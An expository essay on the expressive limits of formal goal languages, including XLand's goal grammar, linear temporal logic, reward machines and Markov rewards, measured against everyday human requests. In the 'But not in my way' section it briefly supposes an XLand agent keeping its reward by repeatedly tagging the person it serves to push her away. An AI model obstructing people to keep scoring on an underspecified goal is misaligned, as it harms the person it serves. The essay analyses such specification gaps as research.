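# What formal goal languages can and cannot express of human requests

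## Requests, formal goals and what it means to express one in the other

A formal goal language is a small artificial language for stating what an agent, a program that acts in some environment, should bring about. Its statements are exact enough for a computer to check whether they hold. People usually make requests in ordinary words instead, and rely on the listener to understand what they want. How far formal statements can replace such requests is a question about both logic and how requests work, and it matters in practice to people who train agents.

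Suppose someone says to a housemate, "Could you tidy the table before my mother comes?" A programmer who wanted a robot to do the job might write down this goal:

on(cup, shelf) AND NOT on(plate, table)

Here on(cup, shelf) is a predicate, a yes/no test on the state of the world that is true when the cup is on the shelf. The words AND, OR and NOT combine predicates into formulas. The whole formula is true when the cup is on the shelf and the plate is off the table, and a computer that tracks the positions of things can check it many times a second. But the formula has no terms for the newspapers, the candle wax, the mother or the deadline. If the cup is on the shelf, the formula is true even when the plate is in the bin. Nothing in it corresponds to "tidy" either. Somebody decided beforehand that tidying this table meant putting the cup on the shelf and taking the plate off the table.

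A goal grammar is a fixed vocabulary of predicates with rules for combining them. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes one that DeepMind built for XLand, a range of simulated 3D games. Its predicates include being near, seeing and holding.

XLand's agents learn by reinforcement, which means they try things, receive a number called the reward, and adjust to collect more of it. XLand uses a scripted reward, which a program computes by a rule that the programmers wrote in advance. The agent gets one point at every time step at which the goal formula is true, and otherwise nothing. The alternative is to have people watch the agent and judge what it does, then train a neural network to predict their judgements. This network, called a learned reward model, then supplies the reward.

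Human judging is slow and expensive, especially at the start of training. As DeepMind's Interactive Agents Group (2020) explained in *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, an agent that succeeds once in a thousand attempts needs about a thousand attempts before a judge sees a success. With a scripted reward, nobody has to watch the failures, and one XLand agent had trained on some 700,000 games. If checkable goals could stand in for what people ask, they would save a great deal of human labour. Yet the group saw no way to avoid human judgement for its own agents, which were meant to be useful to people, because it could find no agreed rule for what counts as "useful". DeepMind's *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022) gives the example of the request "Put the ball close to the box". Inside the box is arguably as close as the ball can get, but probably not where the speaker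 wants it.

### The sentence, the request and what would satisfy it

"Could you tidy the table before my mother comes?" is grammatically a question about ability, which "Yes, I could" would answer, but people hear it as a request. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives a similar example, "Can you pass the salt?", which works as a request if the speaker intends it as one and the hearer is in a position to recognize that. Some philosophers think the speaker performs only one act, asking a question, and the context reveals what the speaker hopes for. On either view, the hearer has to work out what the speaker wants done.

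A request is therefore distinct from the sentence used to make it. A caterer might use the same words about a table laid for fifty, and doing what she asked would then involve something quite different. An occupational therapist might use them to find out whether a patient is able to do the task. Someone can also make the housemate's request without mentioning tidying, by saying "The table's a mess and Mum's due at six." Here, a request means what a particular person asks of a particular addressee on a particular occasion.

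Every request has a satisfaction condition, which is what must be true of the outcome, or of how it came about, for the request to count as fulfilled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy introduces satisfaction as a generalisation of truth. An assertion is satisfied when it is true, and an imperative is satisfied when the world comes to conform to it. The entry also retells Elizabeth Anscombe's story of a man who shops from his wife's list while a detective writes down whatever he buys. At the checkout the two lists match item for item, but the shopping has to fit the wife's list, whereas the detective's list has to fit the shopping.

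The formula on(cup, shelf) can be a report or a goal. It becomes a goal when somebody rewards an agent for making it true. It is therefore not a flaw in a goal grammar that its formulas are not themselves requests. The fair comparison is between the conditions under which a formula is true and the conditions under which the request is satisfied.

It is not always easy to determine what would satisfy a request. In one of the Interactive Agents Group's recorded games, a participant looking at a red toy aeroplane typed "please lift the object next to the magenta table". The other participant lifted a blue keyboard, which was also next to the table. The researchers counted this as a success, although they presumed the first participant meant the aeroplane. They were right if the words determine what satisfies the request, but probably wrong if the speaker's intention does. This question has to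 be settled before asking whether a formula expresses a request, because otherwise there is nothing definite for the formula to match.

### Expressibility

Fix a request, and let C be a set of cases, where a case is one complete way things might go after the request: the scene at the start, what then happens, how it ends. The satisfaction condition sorts the cases. Write S(c) = 1 if the request counts as fulfilled in case c, and S(c) = 0 if not. A formula φ sorts them too, with φ(c) = 1 where it is true and 0 where it is false. The request is expressible in a grammar, over the set C, if the grammar contains some formula φ such that

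φ(c) = S(c) for every case c in C.

A single formula has to cover all the cases, so it must be true whenever the request has been met and false whenever it hasn't. The cup-and-plate formula fails on both counts. It is true when the plate has gone into the bin, and it is false when the housemate has cleared everything away properly and put the cup in a cupboard.

Whether a formula expresses a request depends on the choice of C, so a claim that a request "can be formalised" is incomplete unless it states which cases it covers. In a simulator that contains one cup, one plate, one shelf and one table, where nothing breaks and nobody visits, the same formula might agree with the speaker's verdict in every case that can arise, but it does not do so in an actual kitchen.

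Reinforcement learning research has its own definitions of this kind. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who must use a reward to convey a task to a learning agent, Bob. They separate what a task is from whether a reward can express it, and formally define a task in three ways, as a set of acceptable behaviours, a ranking of behaviours, or a ranking of the courses of events that behaviour leads to. For each definition, they prove that there are tasks that no reward can express if it depends only on the latest step. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compare 17 ways of stating objectives. They count one as at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking of behaviours that the other can.

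Both papers compare one formal object with another. Abel and colleagues remark that reward might fail to convey tasks described in natural language, because the two differ so much in abstraction, but they do not pursue the point. When one side of the comparison is a request, asking for a yes/no verdict is more modest than asking for a ranking. A yes/no verdict does leave something out, since a person who wants a tidy table may well prefer very tidy to just tidy enough. But a goal formula is only ever true or false, so a yes/no verdict is the natural place to start.

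### Writing, learning and carrying over

A formula can express a request exactly even if no one would want to write or read it. Suppose ten things might be on the table and (implausibly) that which of them are on it settles whether the table is tidy. There are 1,024 possible arrangements, of which the speaker might approve, say, 300. A formula can express her request exactly by describing each of those 300 with ten predicates or their negations and joining the descriptions with OR. With thirty things, there are over a billion arrangements. *Definability and Interpolation in Philosophy* (van Benthem, 2026) makes a similar point about philosophers who worry that one set of concepts reduces to another, arguing that a definition too unwieldy for humans to grasp need not trouble them much.

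This bears on the claim in DeepMind's 2022 post that most researchers now think it impossible to write code that captures the nuances of such interactions. The post cites no survey, and "impossible" could mean either that no suitable rule exists or that nobody could write one. The second reading seems safer, because a learned reward model is itself a program that scores cases. If it scores them well, then a suitable computable rule exists, though a person could hardly have written it in terms of cups and shelves.

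A formula may match a request perfectly and still be useless for training, because an agent that never happens to lift a cup never earns the reward for putting one on the shelf. Abel and colleagues distinguish reward that defines the task from reward that serves as "bread crumbs" to guide the agent towards it, and they leave learning for later work. Subramani and colleagues argue that none of their 17 formalisms is both dominantly expressive and straightforward to optimise with current techniques. Conversely, the Interactive Agents Group got its agents to follow instructions by having them imitate people, without first writing a formula for each instruction.

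Training on one set of goals might also help an agent with others. Stooke and colleagues report that their agent could play Capture the Flag without having met the game in training. That is impressive, but the goals in Capture the Flag are formulas of the same grammar, so the result concerns transfer from some formulas to others. Practice at putting cups on shelves might also make an agent better at tidying, even if no formula about cups and shelves expresses "tidy". We can only find out by experiment, not by a proof about the grammar.

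### The indistinguishability test

To show that a request is expressible, one produces a formula for it. To show that it is not, one finds two cases that agree on every predicate of the grammar, only one of which fulfils the request. This rules out every possible formula, because AND, OR and NOT compute a formula's truth value only from the values of its predicates. Any formula therefore has the same truth value in both cases and misclassifies one of them.

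Suppose a grammar has only two predicates, on(cup, shelf) and on(plate, table), which are checked when the housemate has finished. In one case, the cup is on the shelf and the washed plate is in the cupboard. In the other, the cup is on the shelf and the plate lies in pieces on the floor. The first predicate is true and the second is false in both cases. Two predicates allow four combinations of true and false, and hence 2⁴ = 16 formulas with different meanings. Each formula has the same truth value in both cases, so none can express the difference that matters to the speaker.

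Adding a third predicate, on(plate, floor), distinguishes the two cases, so failing the test shows only that a particular vocabulary is inadequate. But no number of further predicates about where things end up will distinguish clearing the table an hour before the mother arrives from clearing it an hour after she has left, because the table can look exactly the same at the end.

The idea comes from the foundations of mathematics. In 1900 the Italian logician Alessandro Padoa told the International Congress of Philosophy in Paris how to show that one basic notion of a theory cannot be defined from the rest. As Hodges (2007) explains in *Tarski on Padoa's method*, one gives two models of the theory (interpretations that make its axioms true) that are identical except for that notion. Hodges works through Lindenbaum's 1926 example about points on a line, which shows that "strictly between" cannot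 be defined using only the relation "this pair is as far apart as that pair". One can rearrange the points, sliding some of them by an irrational distance, so that equally distant pairs remain equally distant and unequal pairs unequal, but some point no longer lies between its old neighbours.

Padoa also claimed the converse, that where no such pair of models exists, a definition must exist. Hodges notes that this is false in general, but Evert Willem Beth proved in 1953 that it holds for first-order logic, the standard logic of "every" and "some" applied to individual things. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Beth definability theorem*, few logics have this property, and first-order logic loses it if one considers only finite structures. Tables have finitely many things on them, so for a grammar with "every" and "some" that is meant to cover tables of any finite size, there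 may be no formula even when no pair of cases fails the test.

There is no such gap in a grammar with a fixed, finite list of predicates and only AND, OR and NOT, and showing this doesn't require Beth's theorem. If the values of the predicates always settle whether the request is fulfilled, we can list every combination of values for which it is fulfilled and join them with OR, as with the 300 approved tables. A request is therefore inexpressible in such a grammar if and only if two cases agree on all the predicates but differ on whether the request is fulfilled.

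The test checks for what philosophers call supervenience. One kind of fact supervenes on another if the first cannot differ without some difference in the second. Van Benthem mentions the moral and factual aspects of a situation as a standard example. Tidiness could depend entirely on physical facts and still fail the test for a grammar that records only a few of them. A failure may occur because the grammar has too few predicates, which adding more would fix, or because it lacks something that no predicate of the same kind could supply.

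## The XLand goal language and its exact limit

XLand's goal language is small enough to examine completely. An XLand world contains movable objects in three colours (black, purple and yellow) and four shapes (cube, sphere, pyramid and slab). Up to three players move among them, over floors of different colours. Stooke and colleagues define four relations between these things, each with a rule that the simulator can compute:

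- near(a, b) is true when the two are at most a metre apart, measured roughly from surface to surface. (A player is 1.65 metres tall.)
- on(a, b) is true when a player or object touches the upper surface of a floor of a given colour.
- hold(a, b) is true when a player is holding an object, which players do with a kind of beam.
- see(a, b) depends on what a is. If a is a player, b must appear in its field of view. If a is an object, a straight line between the centres of a and b must be unobstructed.

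An atomic predicate applies one of these relations to particular things, as in near(purple sphere, opponent). The paper lists 212 of them: 54 with near, 74 with see, 18 with hold and 66 with on. Some simple requests fall outside this list. No predicate mentions a slab, although every world in the researchers' test set contains three slabs. Things can only be "on" a floor, so no goal can require putting the sphere on top of the cube. The list has no near(me, opponent), so a goal can't express another player's request to "stay close to me" either. "Opponent" covers any other player, even a partner. In a three-player game, near(purple sphere, opponent) is true if either of the other players is near the sphere, so no goal can require the agent to take the sphere to a particular one. Adding predicates could fill these gaps, and Stooke and colleagues note that the system allows it.

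A goal combines predicates in disjunctive normal form (DNF). It is an "or" of alternatives, which the paper calls options, and each option is an "and" of predicates or their negations. The paper's example, written out in full, is

(hold(me, purple sphere) AND near(me, yellow sphere))
OR (near(me, yellow sphere) AND see(me, opponent) AND NOT hold(opponent, yellow sphere))

The agent receives the goal as a matrix, along with codes for the predicates. Each entry in the matrix is 1 if a predicate appears, 0 if it is absent and −1 if it appears negated. The English versions in the paper are for human readers.

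To compute the reward in a state s, the program counts each true predicate (or true negation) as 1 and each false one as 0, and then takes

r(s) = max over options of [ min over the predicates in that option ]

Suppose the agent is near the yellow sphere, sees an opponent whose hands are empty, and holds nothing itself. The minimum over the first option is 0, because the agent has no purple sphere. The minimum over the second is 1, because all three of its parts are true. The maximum is therefore 1, and the agent gets its point. If it now picks up a purple sphere, both options are true and it still gets one point. It has no reason to prefer either option, except that one may be quicker to reach or easier to keep up. People who offer a choice sometimes prefer one of the options themselves.

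An episode lasts 900 time steps, or two minutes of real time, and the agent's return for the episode is

R = γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γ⁹⁰⁰r₉₀₀

where r₁ is the reward at the first step and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. The agent learns to maximise the expected value of R, which is the number of time steps at which the goal holds, with earlier steps counting for more. In training γ was 0.99, so a point earned a minute into the game counts for about a hundredth of a point earned at the start.

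A surprising amount fits into this format. In two-player hide-and-seek, the seeker's goal is see(me, opponent) and the hider's is NOT see(opponent, me), where "me" is whichever player has the goal. Exactly one of them scores at every step. The researchers also built a version of rock-paper-scissors out of three coloured spheres. Holding the yellow sphere scores unless the opponent holds yellow or purple, holding purple scores unless the opponent holds purple or black, and holding black scores unless the opponent holds black or yellow. Players therefore have reason to watch each other and switch spheres. This goal has three options of three predicates each and uses six different predicates in all. That is the maximum the researchers allowed in their test games, a limit they set so that people could understand the games quickly.

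### Every combination of the given predicates

Stooke and colleagues remark that DNF "can express any Boolean formula". This is a standard theorem and it is true, but it is easy to take it for more than it is. A Boolean formula is anything one can build from some given predicates with AND, OR and NOT. The theorem says that one can always rewrite such a formula as an "or" of "ands", however its brackets are nested. For instance,

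(A OR B) AND (C OR D)

becomes

(A AND C) OR (A AND D) OR (B AND C) OR (B AND D).

So the DNF format's only drawback is that it can make goals longer. The rewritten formula has four options, and if A, B, C and D are independent, no shorter DNF version exists. This fairly ordinary goal ("have one of these and one of those") is therefore too long for the researchers' test games.

Readers of the paper have also noticed that random sampling will hardly ever produce such a goal, because its four options have to fit together in a particular pattern. If one draws four different two-predicate options at random from six predicates and their negations, about one draw in 680 has the pattern. With 200 predicates, about one in 540 million does. Random sampling also almost never gave Stooke and colleagues a fully competitive game, so they started from random games and flipped, added or removed predicates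 until competitiveness and balance came close to chosen values. How often an agent meets a kind of goal in training affects what it learns but doesn't change which goals exist in the language.

For that, we can count, as with the 16 formulas about the cup and the plate. Let the description of a state be the list of truth values that d predicates have in it. There are at most 2^d descriptions, and fewer if some combinations are physically impossible. The paper itself defines a goal as a mapping that labels each description as rewarding or not, so the number of distinct goals is at most

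2^(2^d).

Three predicates, such as near(purple sphere, yellow cube), hold(me, purple sphere) and see(me, opponent), give 2³ = 8 descriptions and 2⁸ = 256 goals. Two of these goals are trivial: one rewards every state and the other rewards none, so all behaviour is equally good under either. A fourth predicate raises the numbers to 16 descriptions and 65,536 goals. With all 212 predicates, there are up to 6.6 × 10⁶³ descriptions, and the number of goals has about 2 × 10⁶³ digits.

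DNF can express every one of these goals, given enough options. The indistinguishability test therefore identifies exactly the requests about a state that the language cannot express. These are the requests whose verdict differs between two states with the same description.

The paper's own counts are much smaller than the bound because they assume short goals. With about 200 predicates and goals of three options with three predicates each, Stooke and colleagues count more than 10¹⁸ different goals and more than 10³⁷ two-player games, a space they call vast. On its website, DeepMind (2021) described the learning process as potentially open-ended, "limited only by the expressivity of the environment space and agent neural network". The word "only" understates this limit. A language with a coarse vocabulary can still express a large number of goals, but they are all defined over the same descriptions,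 so no goal can distinguish between two situations that share a description. Similarly, a grid of sixteen squares, each black or white, can show 65,536 different pictures but no line thinner than a square.

### "But not in my way"

Suppose a person controls one player, an agent controls the other, and the person tells the agent, "Put the purple sphere by the yellow cube, but not in my way." To set vagueness aside for now, let "by" mean exactly what near means, which is within a metre.

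The two players stand side by side on a grey floor, facing a wall four metres away. The wall has a gap just wide enough for a player, and the speaker wants to go through it. The researchers' test worlds include door-like bottlenecks like this. The yellow cube stands against the wall, immediately to the left of the gap, and the only other object is the sphere. States A and B differ only in where the agent has put the sphere. In state A, it is 30 centimetres to the left of the cube. In state B, it is 30 centimetres to the right of the cube, directly in front of the gap.

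| Predicate | State A: sphere left of the cube | State B: sphere in front of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| near(purple sphere, yellow cube) | true | true |
| near(purple sphere, either player) | false | false |
| near(yellow cube, either player) | false | false |
| see(either player, either object) | true | true |
| see(either object, either player) | true | true |
| see(purple sphere, yellow cube) | true | true |
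| see(either player, the other player) | false | false |
| hold(either player, either object) | false | false |
| on(any of the four, grey floor) | true | true |
| Is the request fulfilled? | yes | no |

The remaining predicates all concern objects or floor colours that neither state contains. The two states therefore have the same description, so no XLand goal, however many options it has, can express her request over any set of cases that includes both.

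The trouble is that walls, gaps and routes enter the vocabulary only as colours of floor. If the designer had laid a white floor in front of the gap, the goal

near(purple sphere, yellow cube) AND NOT on(purple sphere, white floor)

would separate A from B. Over a set of worlds in which white always marks the speaker's route, it might even express what she asked for. But then somebody has worked out her route in advance and painted it on the ground.

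Adding NOT near(purple sphere, opponent), which XLand can express, would not reliably detect the blocked gap. It does not distinguish the two states above, since she is four metres from the sphere in both. When she later walks up to the gap in state B, she comes within a metre of the sphere and the agent stops scoring. But the agent would also stop scoring whenever she walked past the sphere on open floor, where it is in nobody's way. Some players also carry a tagging gadget, which removes another player from the world for three seconds and returns them to where they started. An agent with that gadget could keep its points by tagging her each time she came close, which would seriously obstruct her.

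### What happened earlier

The two states above differ physically, and a richer vocabulary could tell them apart. Requests about a course of events fail in XLand for a different reason. The reward at each step depends only on the state at that step, which includes positions, orientations and velocities but no record of how they came about.

An agent told to "touch the blue floor first, then pick up the purple sphere" can end up in exactly the same state whether it touched the floor first or went straight for the sphere. No predicate of the present state can distinguish the two cases, whether or not it is on XLand's list of 212.

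Duration raises the same problem. Ten seconds are 75 time steps, so a request to hold the sphere for ten seconds is fulfilled at the 75th step. Under the goal hold(me, purple sphere), the agent gets a point at every step it holds the sphere, both before and after the 75th. No formula of the current state can become true only after 75 steps of holding, because the state at that moment can be identical to the state ten steps earlier.

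The goal language captures "Look at the other player once, then leave her alone" even less well. The goal see(me, opponent) gives a reward at every step at which the agent sees the other player, so the agent does best by staring for the full two minutes. Under the negated goal, it does best by never looking. For the same reason, XLand's hide-and-seek might puzzle somebody who asked for the children's game. In the children's game, the seeker counts with closed eyes, and the round ends once she finds somebody. XLand's seeker scores at every step at which the hider is in view, so it has to keep watching after finding the hider.

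The agent's network carries information from one observation to the next, so the agent could remember having touched the blue floor. But the reward has no memory, and temporal logics and reward machines are ways of giving it one.

### XLand's successors

XLand 2.0, which DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) introduced in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, kept XLand's goal language and added "production rules" to its physics. A goal is still a yes/no function of the state, written in a synthetic language, and the agent still gets a reward if and only if the goal holds. Each production rule has a condition, such as near(yellow sphere, black cube), and a list of objects. When the condition becomes true, the objects in the condition disappear and the listed objects appear. The designers can hide all or part of a rule, so that the agent has to find out by experiment which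 objects combine. They estimate that there are over 10⁴⁰ possible tasks.

Production rules let the language express something like order. Suppose a world starts without a purple cube, and one appears only when the yellow sphere meets the black cube. An agent with the goal hold(me, purple cube) has to bring those two together first, so a formula that mentions the purple cube is indirectly about what happened earlier. A designer can therefore express some requests about sequence by building a world in which events in the requested order produce an object. But this depends on somebody writing the world's rules to suit the request, and without such a rule the language still cannot express "first this, then that".

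DeepMind did not release either version of XLand. Brennan, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Using Unity to Help Solve Reinforcement Learning*, built an open-source counterpart called OpenXLand. A production rule in XLand 2.0 has a single condition, whereas one in OpenXLand can require several at once. OpenXLand has seven shapes and over twenty colours, which makes more than 150 kinds of object, compared with XLand's nine. It writes goals as production rules that give a reward, so a single language covers both goals and rules. The first release has no "see", so it cannot express hide-and-seek.

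The new conditions pickup, throw and drop are the more interesting additions for expressing requests. They respond to an action by the agent, whereas hold describes a state. "Throw the ball" is a request for an event, and XLand had no predicate for events. The new conditions still cover only what is happening now, not what happened earlier.

Brennan and colleagues went further when they rebuilt an existing memory test, in which an agent searches a maze for one target after another. They added an effect that gives the reward, switches off the current rule and switches on another at random. A rule that switches itself off after giving the reward can express "once, then stop". This works because the simulator now stores which rules are active, which gives the reward a small memory.

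XLand-MiniGrid, by Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), simplifies the goals and moves the idea to a flat grid of tiles, where it runs at millions of steps per second. A goal there is one test from a fixed list with its arguments filled in, such as whether two given objects lie on neighbouring tiles. The program stores it as a short row of numbers and checks it only after certain actions. Each task has one such goal and up to eighteen rules, and the ready-made benchmarks contain up to three million different sets of rules and goals. Nearly all of this variety comes from the rules. With ten colours and seven shapes there are 70 kinds of object, so the test for two different kinds lying side by side has only 2,415 versions. *XLand-100B* (2024), a large dataset based on these environments, likewise describes goals as checking predefined conditions without changing anything. As a language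 for requests, this is a step back from the 2021 XLand, since a task's goal no longer combines predicates with AND, OR and NOT. But the benchmarks were made to study how fast an agent adapts to rules it doesn't know, not to express requests, and in the standard set-up the agent doesn't know the goal either.

Researchers still use these tasks. In *State Trace Rationale as Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning*, Nasir, James and colleagues (2026) trained agents on sixty of them, with goals such as AgentHold, AgentNear and TileNear (two objects on neighbouring tiles). The agents also learn to predict a short text, which a program fills in from a template, describing their situation and the goal in words such as "near purple square". Translating a formula into English is easy here because the formula already contains everything the sentence has to convey.

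Their scoring differs from XLand's. An episode lasts at most 243 steps, and an agent that reaches the goal at step t gets a single reward of

1 − 0.9 × t/243.

Success after 81 steps earns 0.7, and success at the last step earns 0.1. Under this rule, an agent with a near goal scores once for bringing the two objects together, and scores more if it is quick. In XLand, it scores for as long as the objects stay together. The same formula can therefore express two different requests, "put the sphere by the cube" and "keep the sphere by the cube", and only the scoring rule determines which one the agent is learning to fulfil.

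## Requests about order, quantity, risk and possibility

More predicates would let XLand's language distinguish more states, but its reward would still depend only on the current state. To study limits like this, which come from the form of the language, we can keep the predicates fixed and change only the rules for building goals from them.

Suppose the speaker with the untidy table asks a household robot, "Clear the table before my mother comes, and never enter the bedroom." A program can check three facts at every time step: clear (nothing is on the table), here (the mother is in the flat) and bedroom (the robot is in the bedroom).

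### Order and time

Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds four operators to AND, OR and NOT:

- NEXT p is true if p is true one step later.
- ALWAYS p is true if p is true now and at every later step.
- EVENTUALLY p is true if p is true now or at some later step.
- p UNTIL q is true if q is true now or at some later step, and p is true at every step before that.

An LTL formula is true or false of a whole course of events. The request might become

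(NOT here UNTIL (clear AND NOT here)) AND ALWAYS NOT bedroom

This is true if the table is clear at some moment before the mother arrives and the robot is never in the bedroom. But it is also true if the robot clears the table and then piles the post on it before she comes. To rule that out, we can replace the first part with

NOT here UNTIL (clear AND NOT here AND (clear UNTIL here))

The new formula requires the table to stay clear until she arrives. If she cancels her visit, the formula is false even if the robot cleared the table in time, but another clause could cover that case. LTL can express each of these readings, but somebody has to choose one.

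A reward machine, which Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018, does the same job with a small amount of memory. It has a finite set of internal states. At each time step it takes in which facts are true, moves to another internal state or stays put, and pays a reward that depends on the move. The machine for this request needs one more fact, over, which becomes true when the evening ends:

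| Internal state | Facts at this step | Next internal state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | bedroom | Failed | 0 |
| Waiting | here | Failed | 0 |
| Waiting | clear, not here | Ready | 0 |
| Ready | not clear, not here | Waiting | 0 |
| Ready | here | Received | 0 |
| Received | over, not bedroom | Finished | 1 |

The reward machine starts in Waiting, the bedroom row takes priority, and in all other cases the machine stays in its current state and gives no reward. It can't give the reward when the mother arrives, because the robot might still enter the bedroom afterwards. If the evening never ended, it could never give the reward. More generally, *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) equates reward machines with regular expressions, which describe patterns in finite sequences, whereas LTL also covers infinite ones. According to *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*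 (2025), reward machines can express everything LTL can for finite sequences.

Subramani and colleagues trace the difference to continuity. A small change in behaviour can only make a small difference to the value a reward machine assigns, but it can make a large difference to the probability that an LTL formula is true. If a robot enters the bedroom with probability ε at every step, it never enters when ε is 0, but on an infinite run it eventually enters with probability 1 when ε is even slightly above 0. ALWAYS NOT bedroom therefore ranks the robot with ε = 0 first and all the others equal last. No quantity that varies continuously with ε can produce that ranking. When the run has an end point, the probability no longer jumps. For example, a robot with ε = 0.001 has about a 41% chance of staying out for 900 steps. People who say "never" to a household robot usually mean "while you're here",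 so I doubt the difference matters much for ordinary requests.

Both formalisms can express the requests about sequence and duration that XLand's language could not. To express "first this, then that", a machine can change state when the agent touches the blue floor and give reward only if the agent picks up the purple sphere after that. To express holding the sphere for ten seconds, the machine has to count 75 time steps. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes the machine as keeping just enough memory to make the reward Markov again. This means that the reward depends only on the latest step once we count the machine's internal state as part of the situation, so standard learning algorithms work.

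Ordinary reward machines give fixed numbers as rewards, so they can't reproduce noisy rewards. The 2025 paper generalises them so that they can. Zhou and Li went much further and let the tests and rewards be arbitrary functions of the whole history. But *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) points out that this makes the machine unnecessary in theory, since a suitable function could compute the rewards by itself.

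### Quantity

"Put most of the cups on the shelf" concerns a single moment, so memory doesn't help express it. By a standard result, no single first-order formula expresses "most", meaning more than half, for every number of cups.

Each "every" or "some" brings in one cup, so a formula that nests q of them can compare at most q cups at a time. Suppose q cups are on the shelf and q + 1 are off it. The formula has the same truth value as it would with q + 1 on the shelf and q off, because both cases have enough cups of each kind for every comparison it can make. Most of the cups are on the shelf only in the second case, so the formula cannot express "most of the cups are on the shelf". Formulas with deeper nesting require pairs of cases with more cups, and no single pair works for every formula. The indistinguishability test therefore cannot rely on one pair of finite structures to show that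 first-order logic cannot express "most".

For ten particular cups, AND and OR are enough. "At least 6 of 10" in disjunctive normal form needs one alternative for each set of six cups, which makes

10! / (6! × 4!) = 210 alternatives.

No shorter version exists, because each set of six cups needs its own alternative. When exactly six cups are on the shelf, some alternative has to be true, and it has to require all six, or it would still be true with only five. XLand's test games allowed at most three alternatives.

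With an eleventh cup, "most" still means at least six, but the number of alternatives rises to 462. With twenty cups, it is 167,960. The formula for ten cups can also be wrong when there are eleven. If five of the original cups and the new one are on the shelf, most of the cups are there, but the formula is false. A formula of this kind can therefore express "most" if every case contains the same ten cups, but no single one can if people can keep buying cups.

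A language that can count removes the problem with one short formula:

number of cups on the shelf > number of cups off the shelf

First-order logic alone is still useful for requests containing "every". *FORM* (2025) labels the transitions of a reward machine with first-order formulas, so "every cup is on the shelf" needs only one label, however many cups there are. "Most cups are on the shelf" would need labels that can express counting.

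### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

When Abel and colleagues proved that some tasks are beyond any Markov reward, they took a policy to be a rule that fixes one action for each state, and its value to be the expected discounted total of reward from the start. A reward then expresses one of their three kinds of task under these conditions:

- If the task is a set of acceptable policies, these must all have the highest value, and every other policy a lower one.
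- If the task is a ranking of policies, their values must match the ranking.
- If the task is a ranking of courses of events, the total reward along each must match the ranking.

One example of an inexpressible task is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where the agent may choose any direction but must keep to it.

A household request shows why this happens. Someone tells the robot, "Take the rubbish out through one door and come back through the other." The flat has a front door and a back door, and the robot's state outside, at the bins, is the same whichever door it used. Let the reward for going out be a₁ through the front and a₂ through the back, and the (discounted) reward for coming back b₁ through the front and b₂ through the back. The two plans that fulfil the request earn a₁ + b₂ and a₂ + b₁. The two that don't earn a₁ + b₁ and a₂ + b₂. But

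(a₁ + b₂) + (a₂ + b₁) = (a₁ + b₁) + (a₂ + b₂),

so the good plans earn the same on average as the bad ones, and cannot both earn more than both bad ones. The four plans are policies as well as courses of events, so the example works for all three kinds of task. A reward machine that stores which door the robot used on the way out expresses the request easily.

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) informally restates the theorem as if every finite environment contained an inexpressible set of policies. That is too strong, since the original theorem is only that some environments do. For example, in an environment with one state and two actions, a Markov reward can make either action best or both equally good, which covers every possible request.

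Abel and colleagues found an efficient algorithm that produces a suitable reward for a task or reports that none exists. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, some sets had no suitable reward, so inexpressible tasks are not limited to contrived examples. But the fractions they measured don't show how often people request such tasks, because a random set of policies is a poor stand-in for a human request.

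### Several aims and risk

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, mostly treat a task as a ranking of all policies, including those that choose actions at random. They argue that agents rarely find the best policy in complicated environments, so a reward should also rank the imperfect ones correctly. Their paper has a theorem each for multi-objective, risk-sensitive and modal tasks.

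In a multi-objective task, each aim has its own reward, and a rule combines the expected totals. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can replace the separate rewards only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum. Suppose a robot has one litre of water for two plants, and the rule is to maximise the smaller of the two expected amounts. Giving all the water to one plant scores 0, and splitting it equally scores ½. Under any weighted sum, the equal split's score is the average of the scores for the two one-sided plans, so it can't rank above both. Except in trivial cases, a single Markov reward also can't express "safety first, and speed only to break ties".

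However, the plant rule is an odd way to formalise "look after both plants". A robot that tosses a coin and gives the whole litre to one plant is certain to leave the other dry, but the rule ranks it equal to a robot that splits the water evenly, because each plant's expected share is half a litre in both cases. If the state records how much water each pot has received, a Markov reward equal to the smaller amount, paid at the end, ranks the split above the coin toss. The person's actual wish may therefore be easier to express than the rule that seemed to formalise it.

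To illustrate risk, Skalse and Abate compare a certain 5 points with an even chance of 11 or nothing. The gamble is worth 5.5 on average, but a cautious person may prefer the certain 5. Economists model this caution by applying a function that rises ever more slowly, such as the square root, to the points. The certain option then scores √5, about 2.2, and the gamble averages half of √11, about 1.7. Skalse and Abate prove that if the discount factor is at least 0.5, no second Markov reward can have a total that is always the square root of the first one's. Any Markov reward that ranks all courses of events in the same order as the first has totals that are a rescaled version of the first one's, with a constant added.

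Intuitively, whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much one already has, and a Markov reward doesn't track that. The proof covers every sequence of states and actions, including those that can't occur in a given environment. But in an environment where each state can be reached in only one way, the state determines the history, so a suitable reward can exist. Adding the running total to the state helps for the same reason.

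### Staying able to return

Skalse and Abate's modal tasks depend on what an agent could do as well as what it does. Their example is the instruction that the agent should always be able to return to its starting state, even if it never does.

Two flats can differ only in whether the closed cellar door opens from the inside. In each, a robot walks into the cellar and stays there for the rest of the evening. If the vocabulary covers only positions and movements, both flats produce the same history, but the robot has kept its ability to return in only one of them. By the indistinguishability test, no LTL formula or reward machine over this vocabulary expresses the request to stay able to return, even with a longer memory.

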